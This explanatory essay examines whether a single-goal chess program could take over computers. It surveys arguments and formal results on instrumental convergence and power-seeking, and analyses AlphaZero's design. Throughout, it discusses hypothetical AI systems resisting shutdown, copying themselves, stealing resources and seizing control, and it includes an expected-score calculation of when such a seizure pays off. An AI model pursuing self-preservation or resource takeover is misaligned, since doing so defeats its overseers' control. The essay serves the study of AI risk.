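# Whether a narrow optimiser could take over computing resources, and what that implies about the definition of intelligence

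## What is a narrow optimiser, and what is the puzzle?

A chess program picks its moves by working through possible continuations and scoring the positions they lead to. With more computers, it can work through more continuations in the same time, so it usually plays better. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a capable enough program with no aim except winning at chess would therefore try to get hold of more computers, including other people's. Critics reply that a program able to do that would no longer be a chess program in any ordinary sense.

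A narrow optimiser is, roughly, a program that searches for the best way to do one thing, such as play chess. Whether such a program could seize computers is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what one takes intelligence to be. Much of the dispute, though, comes from the word "narrow", which people use in at least three senses.

### The basic terms

An *optimiser* is a process that searches among options for those that score best on some measure, called its *objective*. A car's navigation system, for example, compares routes and picks the quickest, so its objective is driving time. Switching the setting from "fastest" to "shortest" changes the objective but leaves the search much the same.

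A *domain* is a field of activity with its own kinds of situation and action. Chess, cooking and tax law are domains, and someone can be good at one and bad at another. A *world model* is a system's internal representation of how its surroundings respond to its actions. For example, a cook uses a world model when she turns down the gas before the milk boils over.

An agent's objective and its world model are separate parts, and much of this report depends on that distinction. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro took it from economics. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) and a talk he gave the same month describe an agent with two components: a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible future, and a set of probabilities, which encode the agent's beliefs about the present state of the world and the effects of its actions. Two machines can share the objective "win chess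 games" even if only one of them has beliefs about anything beyond chess, such as electricity and locks.

An *instrumental subgoal* is something a system pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee was chaired by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, recalled decades later Minsky's remark that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. The subgoal is much bigger than the goal it serves, which is also the odd feature of the chess program that tries to take over the world's computers.

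As a working definition, *general intelligence* is the ability to do well across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Goertzel, who did much to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", conceded in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that it has no precise definition that the field broadly accepts. He did not think this fatal, since biologists manage without a precise definition of life. A *takeover* is the gaining of lasting control of resources against the wishes of those who hold them, so renting a thousand servers does not count.

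### Three senses of "narrow"

A system is *narrow in goal* if it has a single simple objective, whatever abilities serve it. Nothing follows about how clever it is.

An optimiser is *narrow in competence* if it can perform well in only one or a few domains. This is what AI researchers normally mean by "narrow AI". In Goertzel's account, such a system's intelligence is tied to a specific set of tasks and does not carry over to very different contexts, so even a small change in the job typically requires a human to reprogram it. The set of tasks may still be large. Goertzel suggested calling the language models of 2023 "closed-scope" rather than "narrow", because their range was wider than any one person's but, in his view, still limited by what was on the Internet.

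Drexler (2018) pointed out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people call a child intelligent because the child can learn, and an expert intelligent because the expert can already solve hard problems. A person or a program can have one of these abilities without the other. So a program that is good only at chess today might still be able to learn many other things, in which case "narrow in competence" describes its present skills but may no longer be true of it next year.

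A system is *narrow in reach* if its actions and its world model cover only one domain, such as a chessboard. An ordinary chess engine, for example, can output only legal moves. Reach is separate from competence, as another of Drexler's examples shows. He imagined a translation system with wide knowledge of subjects such as history, chemistry and human motivation, because such knowledge improves translations, but which only takes in one string of characters and outputs another.

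The three senses classify four cases differently. The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary superintelligent machine that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

| Case | Narrow in goal? | Narrow in competence? | Narrow in reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes: a won game | Yes: chess only | Yes: legal moves on a board |
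| Paperclip maximiser | Yes: the number of paperclips | No: outperforms people at nearly everything | No: mines, factories, eventually space |
| Computer worm | Yes: more copies of itself | Yes: a few ways into other machines | Yes, but its one domain is computer networks |
| Person obsessed with chess | Nearly: hunger and sleep still intrude | No: ordinary human abilities | No: can buy, borrow or steal a computer |

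The chess engine and the worm get the same three answers, yet only the worm ends up on other people's computers. Counting domains is therefore not enough; it matters which domain a program has. (One can doubt whether a worm is an optimiser at all. A simple one follows fixed steps, and most of the searching went on beforehand, in its author's head.)

### Where the thought experiments came from

Minsky (1984), in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, a text he later revised considerably, warned that the more freedom a servant has in choosing the means, the greater the risk of accidents. He illustrated this with old stories, including Faust and the Sorcerer's Apprentice. He thought the gravest risk would come when people designed goal-achieving programs that would make themselves ever more powerful, because a slight carelessness in the design could then put the machine's goals ahead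 of its makers'.

Minsky's chess version dates from around 1990. Drexler (2015) reported it in a historical note in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, in the same sentence as the thirsty infant. In it, a machine that aims at perfect chess might, as an intermediate step, turn everything the universe has to offer into computers. The word "perfect" matters because a modest computer can beat every human, but perfect play would require so large a search that more hardware would remain useful almost without limit. Minsky was making a point about hierarchies of goals. Drexler's account doesn't specify what abilities the machine would have, and our only source for the remark is his memory of a conversation twenty-five years earlier.

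A better-known version replaces chess with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859. A machine set to prove the hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the job. People usually credit this version to Minsky as well, though there is little documentary evidence. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, credits him only "possibly". The earliest known printed version is in a book-length work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. In his version, the machine converts the whole solar system and exterminates humanity in the process.

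Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the story to illustrate an error he called a subgoal "stomping" on a supergoal, in which a means wrecks the end it was meant to serve. He saw two ways this could happen. The AI might fail to foresee that the conversion would harm people. He thought this unlikely, because a machine intelligent enough to rebuild the solar system would be intelligent enough to notice, and because smaller blunders of the same type would turn up in the laboratory first. Alternatively, the makers might install the proof as the machine's only top-level goal, which he called "sheer gibbering stupidity". That goal leaves out the reason anyone wanted a proof. A proof needs somebody to report it to, and nobody would want one if getting it killed six billion people. The AI has formidable abilities in both cases, and in the second only its goal is narrow.

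Omohundro used the example of a chess robot to show that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He published it in February 2008, in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, and presented the paper there in March. An earlier speaker, on the ethics of military robots, had joked that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines, and Omohundro answered that even those could do harm. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the case for self-protection to the observation that a machine can't play chess once it is off.

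He made the claim for almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, whatever its design. The claim depends heavily on what "sufficiently powerful" means and on his definition of an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. Applying this definition to a chess robot already assumes that the robot considers actions beyond chess moves.

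The paperclip maximiser is slightly older. It appeared in print in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), as an example of why artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He argued that such a machine could have making paperclips as its only goal, and that if well-meaning programmers gave it that goal by mistake, it would turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He did not count Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as superintelligent because it was smart only within one narrow domain. So the best-known single-minded machine in this literature was described from the start as broadly competent.

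### Three claims that do not fit together

The dispute comes down to three claims about the chess program:

1. The program is narrow.
2. The program takes over the world's computers.
3. Taking over the world's computers requires general intelligence.

Each claim is plausible in its own setting, but together they seem inconsistent at first. The last two imply that the program has general intelligence. This conflicts with calling it narrow only if we add the premise that a program with general intelligence cannot be narrow, and whether that premise is true depends on the sense of "narrow".

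If "narrow" means narrow in competence, the premise is true more or less by definition, since nothing can do well in only a few domains and also do well across many. The claims then really conflict, and one of them must be rejected.

If "narrow" means narrow in goal, the premise is false, or at least nobody has shown it to be true. The paperclip maximiser satisfies all three claims (with paperclips in place of chess), and its description contains no contradiction. *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends a general form of this point, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. Someone who rejects that thesis can still raise the puzzle here, but needs an argument that great ability would bring richer goals.

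A third result follows if the program is narrow in reach, meaning that it can model and act on only one domain. If that domain is a board game, the program can't take over anything, however intelligent it is, and the claim about general intelligence is irrelevant to the conflict. If the domain is computer networks, the program's narrow reach doesn't prevent it from taking over computing resources.

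In Omohundro's and Bostrom's accounts, the machine that takes over has a single goal but wide abilities, so it is not narrow in competence. Bostrom stipulates these abilities, while Omohundro expects the machine to acquire them through learning and self-improvement. Omohundro's claim is much stronger because it implies that the machine could start as an ordinary-looking chess program.

Others deny that a narrow optimiser could take over computing resources. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only relative to the search space in which its designers defined it. A strategy outside that space therefore cannot serve the goal, which makes the takeover impossible by definition. Drexler also belongs in this group for many of the systems he has in mind, although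 he relies on engineering rather than definitions. In 2015 he proposed building very capable specialists while controlling what they know about anything outside their job.

The Utrecht argument is right about a program whose objective is a score for board positions. It does not apply to Omohundro's robot, whose utility is the total number of games it wins in the future, because games are events in the world and a power cut can stop them. Omohundro also considered another objective that "winning at chess" could mean, which is to maximise an internal register that counts victories. A machine built to do this would not need to play, since it could just increment the number. The two sides are largely describing different machines, but they still disagree about whether work on stronger chess programs would ever turn a program of the Utrecht kind into one like Omohundro's.

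The remaining option is to deny that taking over computers requires general intelligence. A worm already gets into machines without permission using a handful of tricks, so perhaps a narrow program could manage a full takeover if its competence was in breaking into computers. A lot depends on scale, because infecting some machines for a while is a different task from holding the world's computers against owners who can patch or unplug them. Drexler also raised the possibility that people could assemble individually safe specialist systems into a risky whole. No single part would have general intelligence, and whether the whole did would depend on the definition used.

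## Why would a program with a single objective seek more computing power?

Omohundro argued that a program whose goal is to play good chess should try to get more resources if they would help it play better. He argued similarly that it should resist changes to its goal, because with a different goal it would play less chess, and that it should copy itself and improve its own algorithms. He called these tendencies "drives" in an economic sense, meaning that a system can lack them but will then do worse at achieving its own goal.

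A program could pursue more resources in many ways. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), published on his website Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro listed trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to obtain others' resources. He also described a drive towards efficiency, which would lead the chess robot to improve its search algorithm and get more from its existing machines. A program with this motive might therefore rent a server, steal one, or keep using its own.

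Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis, *instrumental convergence*. Some things, such as survival and resources, would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Much of the later criticism concerns whether the second claim follows from the first.

### The argument in full

For a chess program that seizes computers, the argument needs five premises:

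1. The program's objective concerns events in the world, such as games won.
2. More computing power would help it win.
3. The program can foresee this.
4. The program takes whichever available action its objective ranks highest.
5. Seizing computers promises a better result than any alternative, after allowing for the cost and the risk of failure.

The only explicit claim in the one-sentence version of the argument is that computing power helps, which hardly anyone disputes for chess. Responsible Intelligent Systems denied that the program's objective concerns the world. Whether a chess program could represent hardware at all is a separate question.

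A program can benefit from more computing power without having the foresight to seek it. An ordinary chess engine, for example, searches deeper on a faster machine, though nothing in the engine represents the machine. For the benefit to give the program a reason to act, its world model has to include the program itself, the hardware it runs on, and the link between hardware and results.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow focuses on what it takes to get something useful and what one could do instead. He writes that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. So a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it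 is to "promote" a goal. For a chess program, a natural account is that it promotes its goal by raising its expected score, which lets us put numbers on Gallow's point.

### A worked example with chess ratings

The Elo rating system converts a difference in rating into an expected score per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a player with a rating d points above the opponent's, the expected score is

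E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose a program has the same rating as its opponents, so d = 0 and E = 0.50, and that seizing extra computers would add 60 points to its rating. Its expected score would rise to about 0.585. Suppose also that after a failed attempt the owners shut the program down, so that it scores zero from then on. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the program's expected score from trying is 0.585p, compared with 0.50 if it doesn't try. Trying raises its expected score only if p is greater than 0.50/0.585, or about 85%.

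The bargain gets worse as the program gets stronger:

| Expected score now | Rating lead now | Expected score with 60 more points | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.585 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 191 | 0.809 | 93% |
| 0.90 | 382 | 0.927 | 97% |
| 0.99 | 798 | 0.993 | 99.7% |

For the strongest program in the table, 60 points add less than 0.003 to the score. No score can exceed 1, so returns on computing power diminish as a program approaches that limit. Even to gain unlimited hardware, the strongest program would need a success rate above 99% to justify risking the score it already has.

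This result depends heavily on how much a failed attempt lowers the program's score. If failure only lowers the strongest program's score from 0.99 to 0.98, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 78%. If failure doesn't lower the score at all, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

It also depends on treating the average score as the objective. The total number of wins, which Omohundro's robot counts, has no such ceiling. Suppose a program scores 0.99 per game and has enough hardware for 1,000 games. Twice the hardware would let it play 2,000 games, if it could find the opponents, and raise its total from 990 points to 1,980. Trying to get that hardware would be worthwhile if the chance of success were above 50%, even if failure meant a total of zero. With ten times the hardware, the required chance falls to 10%. Minsky's machine has a third objective,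 perfect play. All three programs are "trying to win at chess" in some ordinary sense, but their reasons to seize a data centre differ enormously in strength.

### A model of agents that gather resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. Its model universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent puts there, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states, and it follows the strategy with the highest utility.

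The model is most useful for a region to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that its utility is the same whatever happens there. One might expect the agent to leave such a region alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares showed when it would not, using what they call a "cheap lunch": a course of action that needs some resources but has no lasting cost and produces new resources, as solar panels eventually repay the energy that went into making them. They proved three things:

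- If a cheap lunch needs only resources that an optimal strategy leaves idle, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
- If those resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
- The same is true of a region the agent does care about, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

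The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares remark that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They illustrate the theorems with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a string of bits. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, flipping a bit uses one unit, and the agent's utility is the number of 1s, with more weight on some regions than on others. If one region has zero weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, the agent burns every bit in that region, or all but one. The agent also interferes with regions that have positive weight, setting their bits to 1 or burning them.

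Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to argue that a powerful machine could take the abundant resources in space and ours as well. They were answering people who expect such machines to ignore humanity because of that abundance. To show that a machine would leave our resources alone, one has to show that taking them would use up more resources than it gained. By the same reasoning, the freedom to build new data centres would not by itself protect the existing ones. The model also predicts trade and cooperation, but only while they bring in more than force would.

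The model, though, leaves out two things that matter for a chess program. In the model, actions always have the effect the agent expects, so no attempt fails and the thresholds in the chess example never arise. The agent also finds the best strategy without effort, so it could gain nothing by thinking longer, whereas a chess program benefits from extra hardware because it cannot search every possible sequence of moves. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that they could represent computing power only crudely, for example by letting the agent act more often once it held certain resources. They suggested that an incentive to acquire computing power might appear only in a model of agents with limited reasoning. Their theorems therefore support Omohundro's argument more directly for energy and matter than for computers.

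### POWER and the value of open options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how often keeping options open is best, across all the objectives an agent might have. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. The agent's action, sometimes together with chance, determines the next state, and each state carries a reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay.

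A smaller graph than theirs can show the idea. From the start, the agent can move either to a hub, from which it can reach three end states, or directly to W. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there.

```
start --> hub --> X or Y or Z
start --> W
```

Turner and colleagues defined the POWER of a state as the future reward an optimal agent could obtain from it, averaged over possible reward functions:

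POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the greatest total discounted reward the agent can obtain from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent at W receives an average reward of 1/2, so the POWER of W is 1/2. At the hub, it can choose the best of three random rewards, which averages 3/4. With two end states to choose from, the average would be 2/3, a value that appears in one of the paper's examples.

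The theorem doesn't rely on random rewards. Any four different rewards can be assigned to X, Y, Z and W in 24 orders. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will go to the largest one, which is beyond the hub in 18 of those orders. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller.

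The proof requires a symmetry in which the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. In the graph, swapping the labels W and X turns the agent's only option at W into one of its options at the hub. With this kind of symmetry, the state with more options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. A related theorem shows that, under a similar condition, policies that maximise average reward tend to end up in the larger set of long-run outcomes.

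Most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of a Pac-Man player who dies by going left but can reach thousands of other outcomes by going elsewhere. For most reward functions, the best policy avoids immediate death, even though most of those functions are nothing like Pac-Man's real score.

The definition of POWER does not by itself imply that optimal policies tend to seek it. Turner showed this in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by constructing an environment in which the move towards more POWER is a detour for most reward functions. POWER is an average over reward functions, so a minority with a lot to gain can raise it even where most favour another route.

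We don't need to count rearrangements for a chess program because we know its objective. An objective that counts future wins ranks shutdown last. The theorem matters for the broader claim that nearly any objective would have this effect. Turner and colleagues proved the theorem for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They only conjectured that such policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. An agent that already has an optimal policy needs no extra computers to improve its choices, so the theorem, like the model of regions, does little to explain why a program would seek hardware for thinking.

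### From optimal policies to trained programs

In reinforcement learning, engineers adjust a network so that actions that led to reward become more likely, rather than installing an optimal policy. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the resulting program need not have reward as a goal. For example, rewarding a system for picking up rubbish strengthens its routines for recognising and collecting rubbish, but the system may never develop the goal of getting reward.

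He later applied this criticism to his own work. Writing as TurnTrout in 2024, he said the idea that such systems maximise reward had led him to misdirect "thousands of hours" into proving power-seeking theorems.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), TurnTrout and Prasad Tadepalli dropped his earlier assumption that agents are optimal. They assumed instead that the decision process is *retargetable*, meaning that changing a setting, such as the utility function, can direct it toward a different outcome. If many more settings direct it toward outcomes that require power than toward outcomes that don't, power-seeking will be common across the settings. The result covers agents that settle for a good enough outcome, and even agents that sample a few plans at random and take the best. He thought this version, unlike the first, had a chance of applying to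 realistic training. But the result is about most settings of a process, so it doesn't establish that a particular trained program, which has only one setting, will seek power.

Board-game programs are a difficult case for Turner's view. In the discussion of his *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, critics pointed to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a trained network with an explicit search through future positions. The critics argued that enough search corrects for errors in the network's judgement, so the program plays to win. Turner replied that most of the search relies on the network's estimates, so the whole system might aim at something that merely accompanied reward in training, such as capturing pieces.

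The critics are right about very long searches, since a search that reaches the end of the game uses the actual result. But AlphaZero searches only through legal moves, so the fact that it maximises its result on the board is no evidence that it would try to acquire hardware.

Another critic in the same discussion doubted that the imperfections of training would make a system safe if an ideal version of it would be dangerous. Relying on them would be like hoping a rocket will reach the moon because the equations ignore some errors. The comparison works if training pushes a system towards maximising reward but falls short. Turner objects that training may produce a system with some other aim.

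### Would nearly any goal lead to resources?

Gallow tested the general thesis with an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. He represents her desires by assigning a number to every way the world could be, drawing each number independently at random with the same average. He also assumes that Sia chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. In a one-off choice between two actions, such as seizing a data centre and leaving it alone, she is then equally likely to prefer either.

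Three biases do appear in more complicated decisions. Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires (at least in many simple cases), and allow more choices later. The last bias resembles Turner's result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a drive for survival. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Roulette allows more later choices, so the bias favours it. A bias towards an action also doesn't make that action probable. If someone asks Gallow for a number up to a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he is unlikely to pick either.

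Critics disagree about which drives are plausible. Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects it, arguing that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to it.

Discussing a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said that critics should object to his way of spreading probabilities over desires, and asked for a better one. The chess robot gives them good reason to object. If the numbers for how much Sia likes each world are independent, we can't infer how much she likes a world with 1,001 wins from how much she likes one with 1,000. But an objective such as "win games" or "make paperclips" ranks worlds by a count, and resources often help to raise that count. Gallow's calculation therefore weakens the claim about almost any goal much more than it weakens Omohundro's example.

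Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the counting argument behind Turner's theorem. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave once it enters. In the small graph, this could mean replacing W with ten linked end states. Ten of the thirteen end states would then be in Dreamland, and about 77% of the reward arrangements would send the agent there. If we accept that result, adding harmless states is an easy way to get agents to give up other activities. If we object that an intelligent agent would see little difference between ten ways of counting sheep and one, then we also have little reason to draw conclusions about shutdown from the number of states.

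This objection seems right about counting, because the count depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. But it doesn't affect the chess robot, which wins no games in any of the ten dream states, so its objective ranks them all equally low.

Thorstad also questioned why we should learn anything about a given agent from rearranging its objectives. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could write down the reverse values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have held them. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

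Other recent work supports a weaker form of the thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney concluded that the thesis contains some truth but may have limited predictive use, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thought it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives the direction of the incentive from premises about persistence rather than relying on Gallow's random desires, but concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do without also knowing the incentive's size.

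### What would restrain a single-minded program?

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that those who expect a catastrophe must show that AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power would be useful to them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a nation-state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

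This is a good reply to sweeping claims about AI systems, but it gives little reassurance about a narrow optimiser. A program whose only objective is to win at chess has, as described, no concern for fairness to weigh against the gain. Only the restraints in the Elo example remain: a ceiling on the score, the resources an attempt would use, and the chance of losing everything.

Thorstad can answer that developers are unlikely to end up with such a program. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This suggests that a system trained on a great deal of human writing can consider more than a crudely stated goal. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence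 of what a system would do given the opportunity, and GPT-4o was not a single-objective optimiser.

### A reason without the means

Benson-Tilsen and Soares described what a powerful agent would do "assuming it could find some way to do it". Turner and colleagues likewise expected their agents to prevent deactivation "if physically possible". AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the basic argument for catastrophic risk with a separate step in which superhuman systems gain power because their greater intelligence makes it easier to get.

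In the chess example, p is the program's chance of seizing the extra computers. A program that is level with its opponents would gain just as much from those computers whether p was 1% or 95%, but it would have a reason to try only at 95%. To raise p, a program would have to get into other people's machines and keep control of them once the owners noticed. A program can have an objective that makes those skills worth having and still lack them.

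## Can a program act outside the domain it was built for?

An ordinary chess engine can't break into a computer. Responsible Intelligent Systems argues that more computing power wouldn't enable it to, because faster hardware doesn't change the program's search space, the set of possibilities its designers gave it to work through. The post makes the same argument about hand-written rules, neural networks and evolutionary methods, which it treats as different ways of finding good strategies in the same game.

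The post expresses doubt that programs have goals at all, since the goals belong to the designers. It grants them goals for the sake of argument by adopting the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. This concession makes it hard to maintain that a takeover is impossible by definition. If "the program wants to win" is only a useful way to predict what the program does, then the goal we should ascribe to it depends on its behaviour. If a program seized servers and won more games as a result, the most useful description would be that it wanted to win and used the servers as a means. Only the way engineers have built a program could rule out this behaviour, and we can check that on a real case.

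### What AlphaZero takes in and puts out

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. Its neural network receives a chess position as 119 "planes", each an 8 × 8 grid of numbers. For example, one plane marks the squares that hold the player's own pawns, and another the opponent's knights. Fourteen planes describe the board at one moment, 12 for the pieces and two for repeated positions. The network receives the last eight moments, which makes 112 planes. The remaining seven record the player's colour, the number of moves so far, both sides' castling rights, and the number of moves without a capture or pawn move, because 50 of those in a row make a draw.

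The network receives no other input, so no plane represents the opponent's identity, the machine the program runs on, or the clock.

From this input, the network computes two things. One is v, an estimate of the result, where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1. The other is a list of probabilities, p, with one entry for each of 4,672 possible moves. The number comes from the geometry of the board. A move starts on one of 64 squares, and from each square there are 73 ways to go:

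- 56 moves in a straight line, as a queen moves (eight directions, up to seven squares)
- 8 knight's moves
- 9 ways for a pawn to reach the last rank and become a knight, bishop or rook

Most of the 4,672 moves are illegal in any given position. The program sets the probabilities of the illegal moves to zero and scales up the rest.

AlphaZero then searches. Starting from the current position, it plays out a line of moves in simulation, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates the result, and that estimate feeds into the average for every move along the line. During training, the program ran 800 of these simulations before each move. In matches, it plays the move that it has explored most. (It can also resign when its chances look poor enough.)

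AlphaZero therefore has no way to choose to rent a server. None of its 4,672 outputs represents that action, and its simulations don't include it, because they only apply the rules of chess to one position to get another. The program can't represent a future in which it has more hardware, so its value estimate, v, can't rank that future above the present one.

### What more computing power changes

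AlphaZero benefits from more computing power. Silver and colleagues measured its strength at different thinking times and found that it gained more from extra time than Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. It lost none of 100 games against Stockfish at a minute per move, running on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips.

The search returns probabilities over the same 4,672 moves whether it runs 800 simulations or 800 billion. More simulations shift the probabilities towards better moves, and with unlimited hardware the program might approach perfect play. More training changes the numbers that the network computes from a position, but not what they represent.

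People have used the same learning method to produce programs that mastered Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. For shogi, the engineers wrote a new encoding with 11,259 moves, supplied the rules, and trained a separate network. The method is therefore more general than any program it produces, but none of those programs moved from one game to another by itself.

In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) wrote that sufficiently advanced AI systems would by default develop a drive to acquire resources, whatever their objective or design. AlphaZero is a problem for claims this broad because it is superhuman at chess, yet its design does not allow for such a drive. Krakovna could fairly answer that AlphaZero is not "sufficiently advanced", but then the phrase has to refer to the breadth of a system's abilities as well as its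 skill at a task.

Suppose the engineers added a 4,673rd output that doubled the number of processors. AlphaZero's search would find no gain in using it, because its simulator would show the same position afterwards. A cruder learner that repeated whatever had tended to come before a win could learn to use the extra output without any representation of a processor.

A program can act outside its domain by planning or by accident. It can plan to do so if its world model includes the outside step and what that step would achieve. It can do so by accident if one of its options has an outside effect that it does not model, and the effect raises its score often enough for learning or evolution to favour that option. In both cases, at least one of its options must have effects beyond the domain.

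### Effects the designers left out

A program's designers may know every option they have given it and still not know what all the options do. Two wiki entries on the Alignment Forum help explain why. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* distinguishes logical chess, in which the board is the entire universe and the rules are the laws of physics, from real-world chess, in which a player can bribe or drug the opponent, or move the pieces while nobody is looking. *Rich domain* ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than logical Go, although tic-tac-toe is a far simpler game. The Utrecht objection is about logical chess, but every actual chess program runs on a machine in the physical world.

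Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* reports the best-known case of a search being affected by its surroundings. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but he wanted to do without one. He plugged ten transistors into a board of programmable switches and used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the switch settings. For each design, a computer set the switches, measured the circuit's output and scored it. The algorithm then built the next generation from the better designs.

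The score rewarded a steady frequency close to the target and a strong output, even if it was only noise. Layzell had found it necessary to reward strong output because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so evolution needed something easier to start from.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But an oscilloscope showed that some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, and those signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to produce a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial.

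In Bird and Layzell's account, the radios scored well without doing the job. Later retellings make them sound more successful. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, writes that the circuit amplified the signal to produce the desired oscillation, and Krakovna describes it in much the same way. Even the successful oscillators were fragile. Some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change the frequency by as much as 30%.

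The algorithm never left its search space, since every radio was a combination of switch settings that Layzell had allowed. He had not anticipated the effect of those settings in a room full of computers. The example shows that a program restricted to a fixed list of options can still have effects its designer did not foresee. It doesn't show that a program can choose something that is not on its list.

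The algorithm did not plan anything, and it had no model of radio waves or circuits. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Bird's guess that one sudden mutation had probably made the reception possible. The algorithm left its intended domain by accident, and its reach remained narrow because it could only set switches and read a score.

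This would be hard to repeat with a chess program. Bird and Layzell list three conditions for a device to develop a new sensor: it is in the physical world, its parts have no fixed function, and those parts respond to many kinds of influence. An ordinary digital computer meets only the first. Engineers design it to keep each transistor clearly on or off, so that stray signals don't matter.

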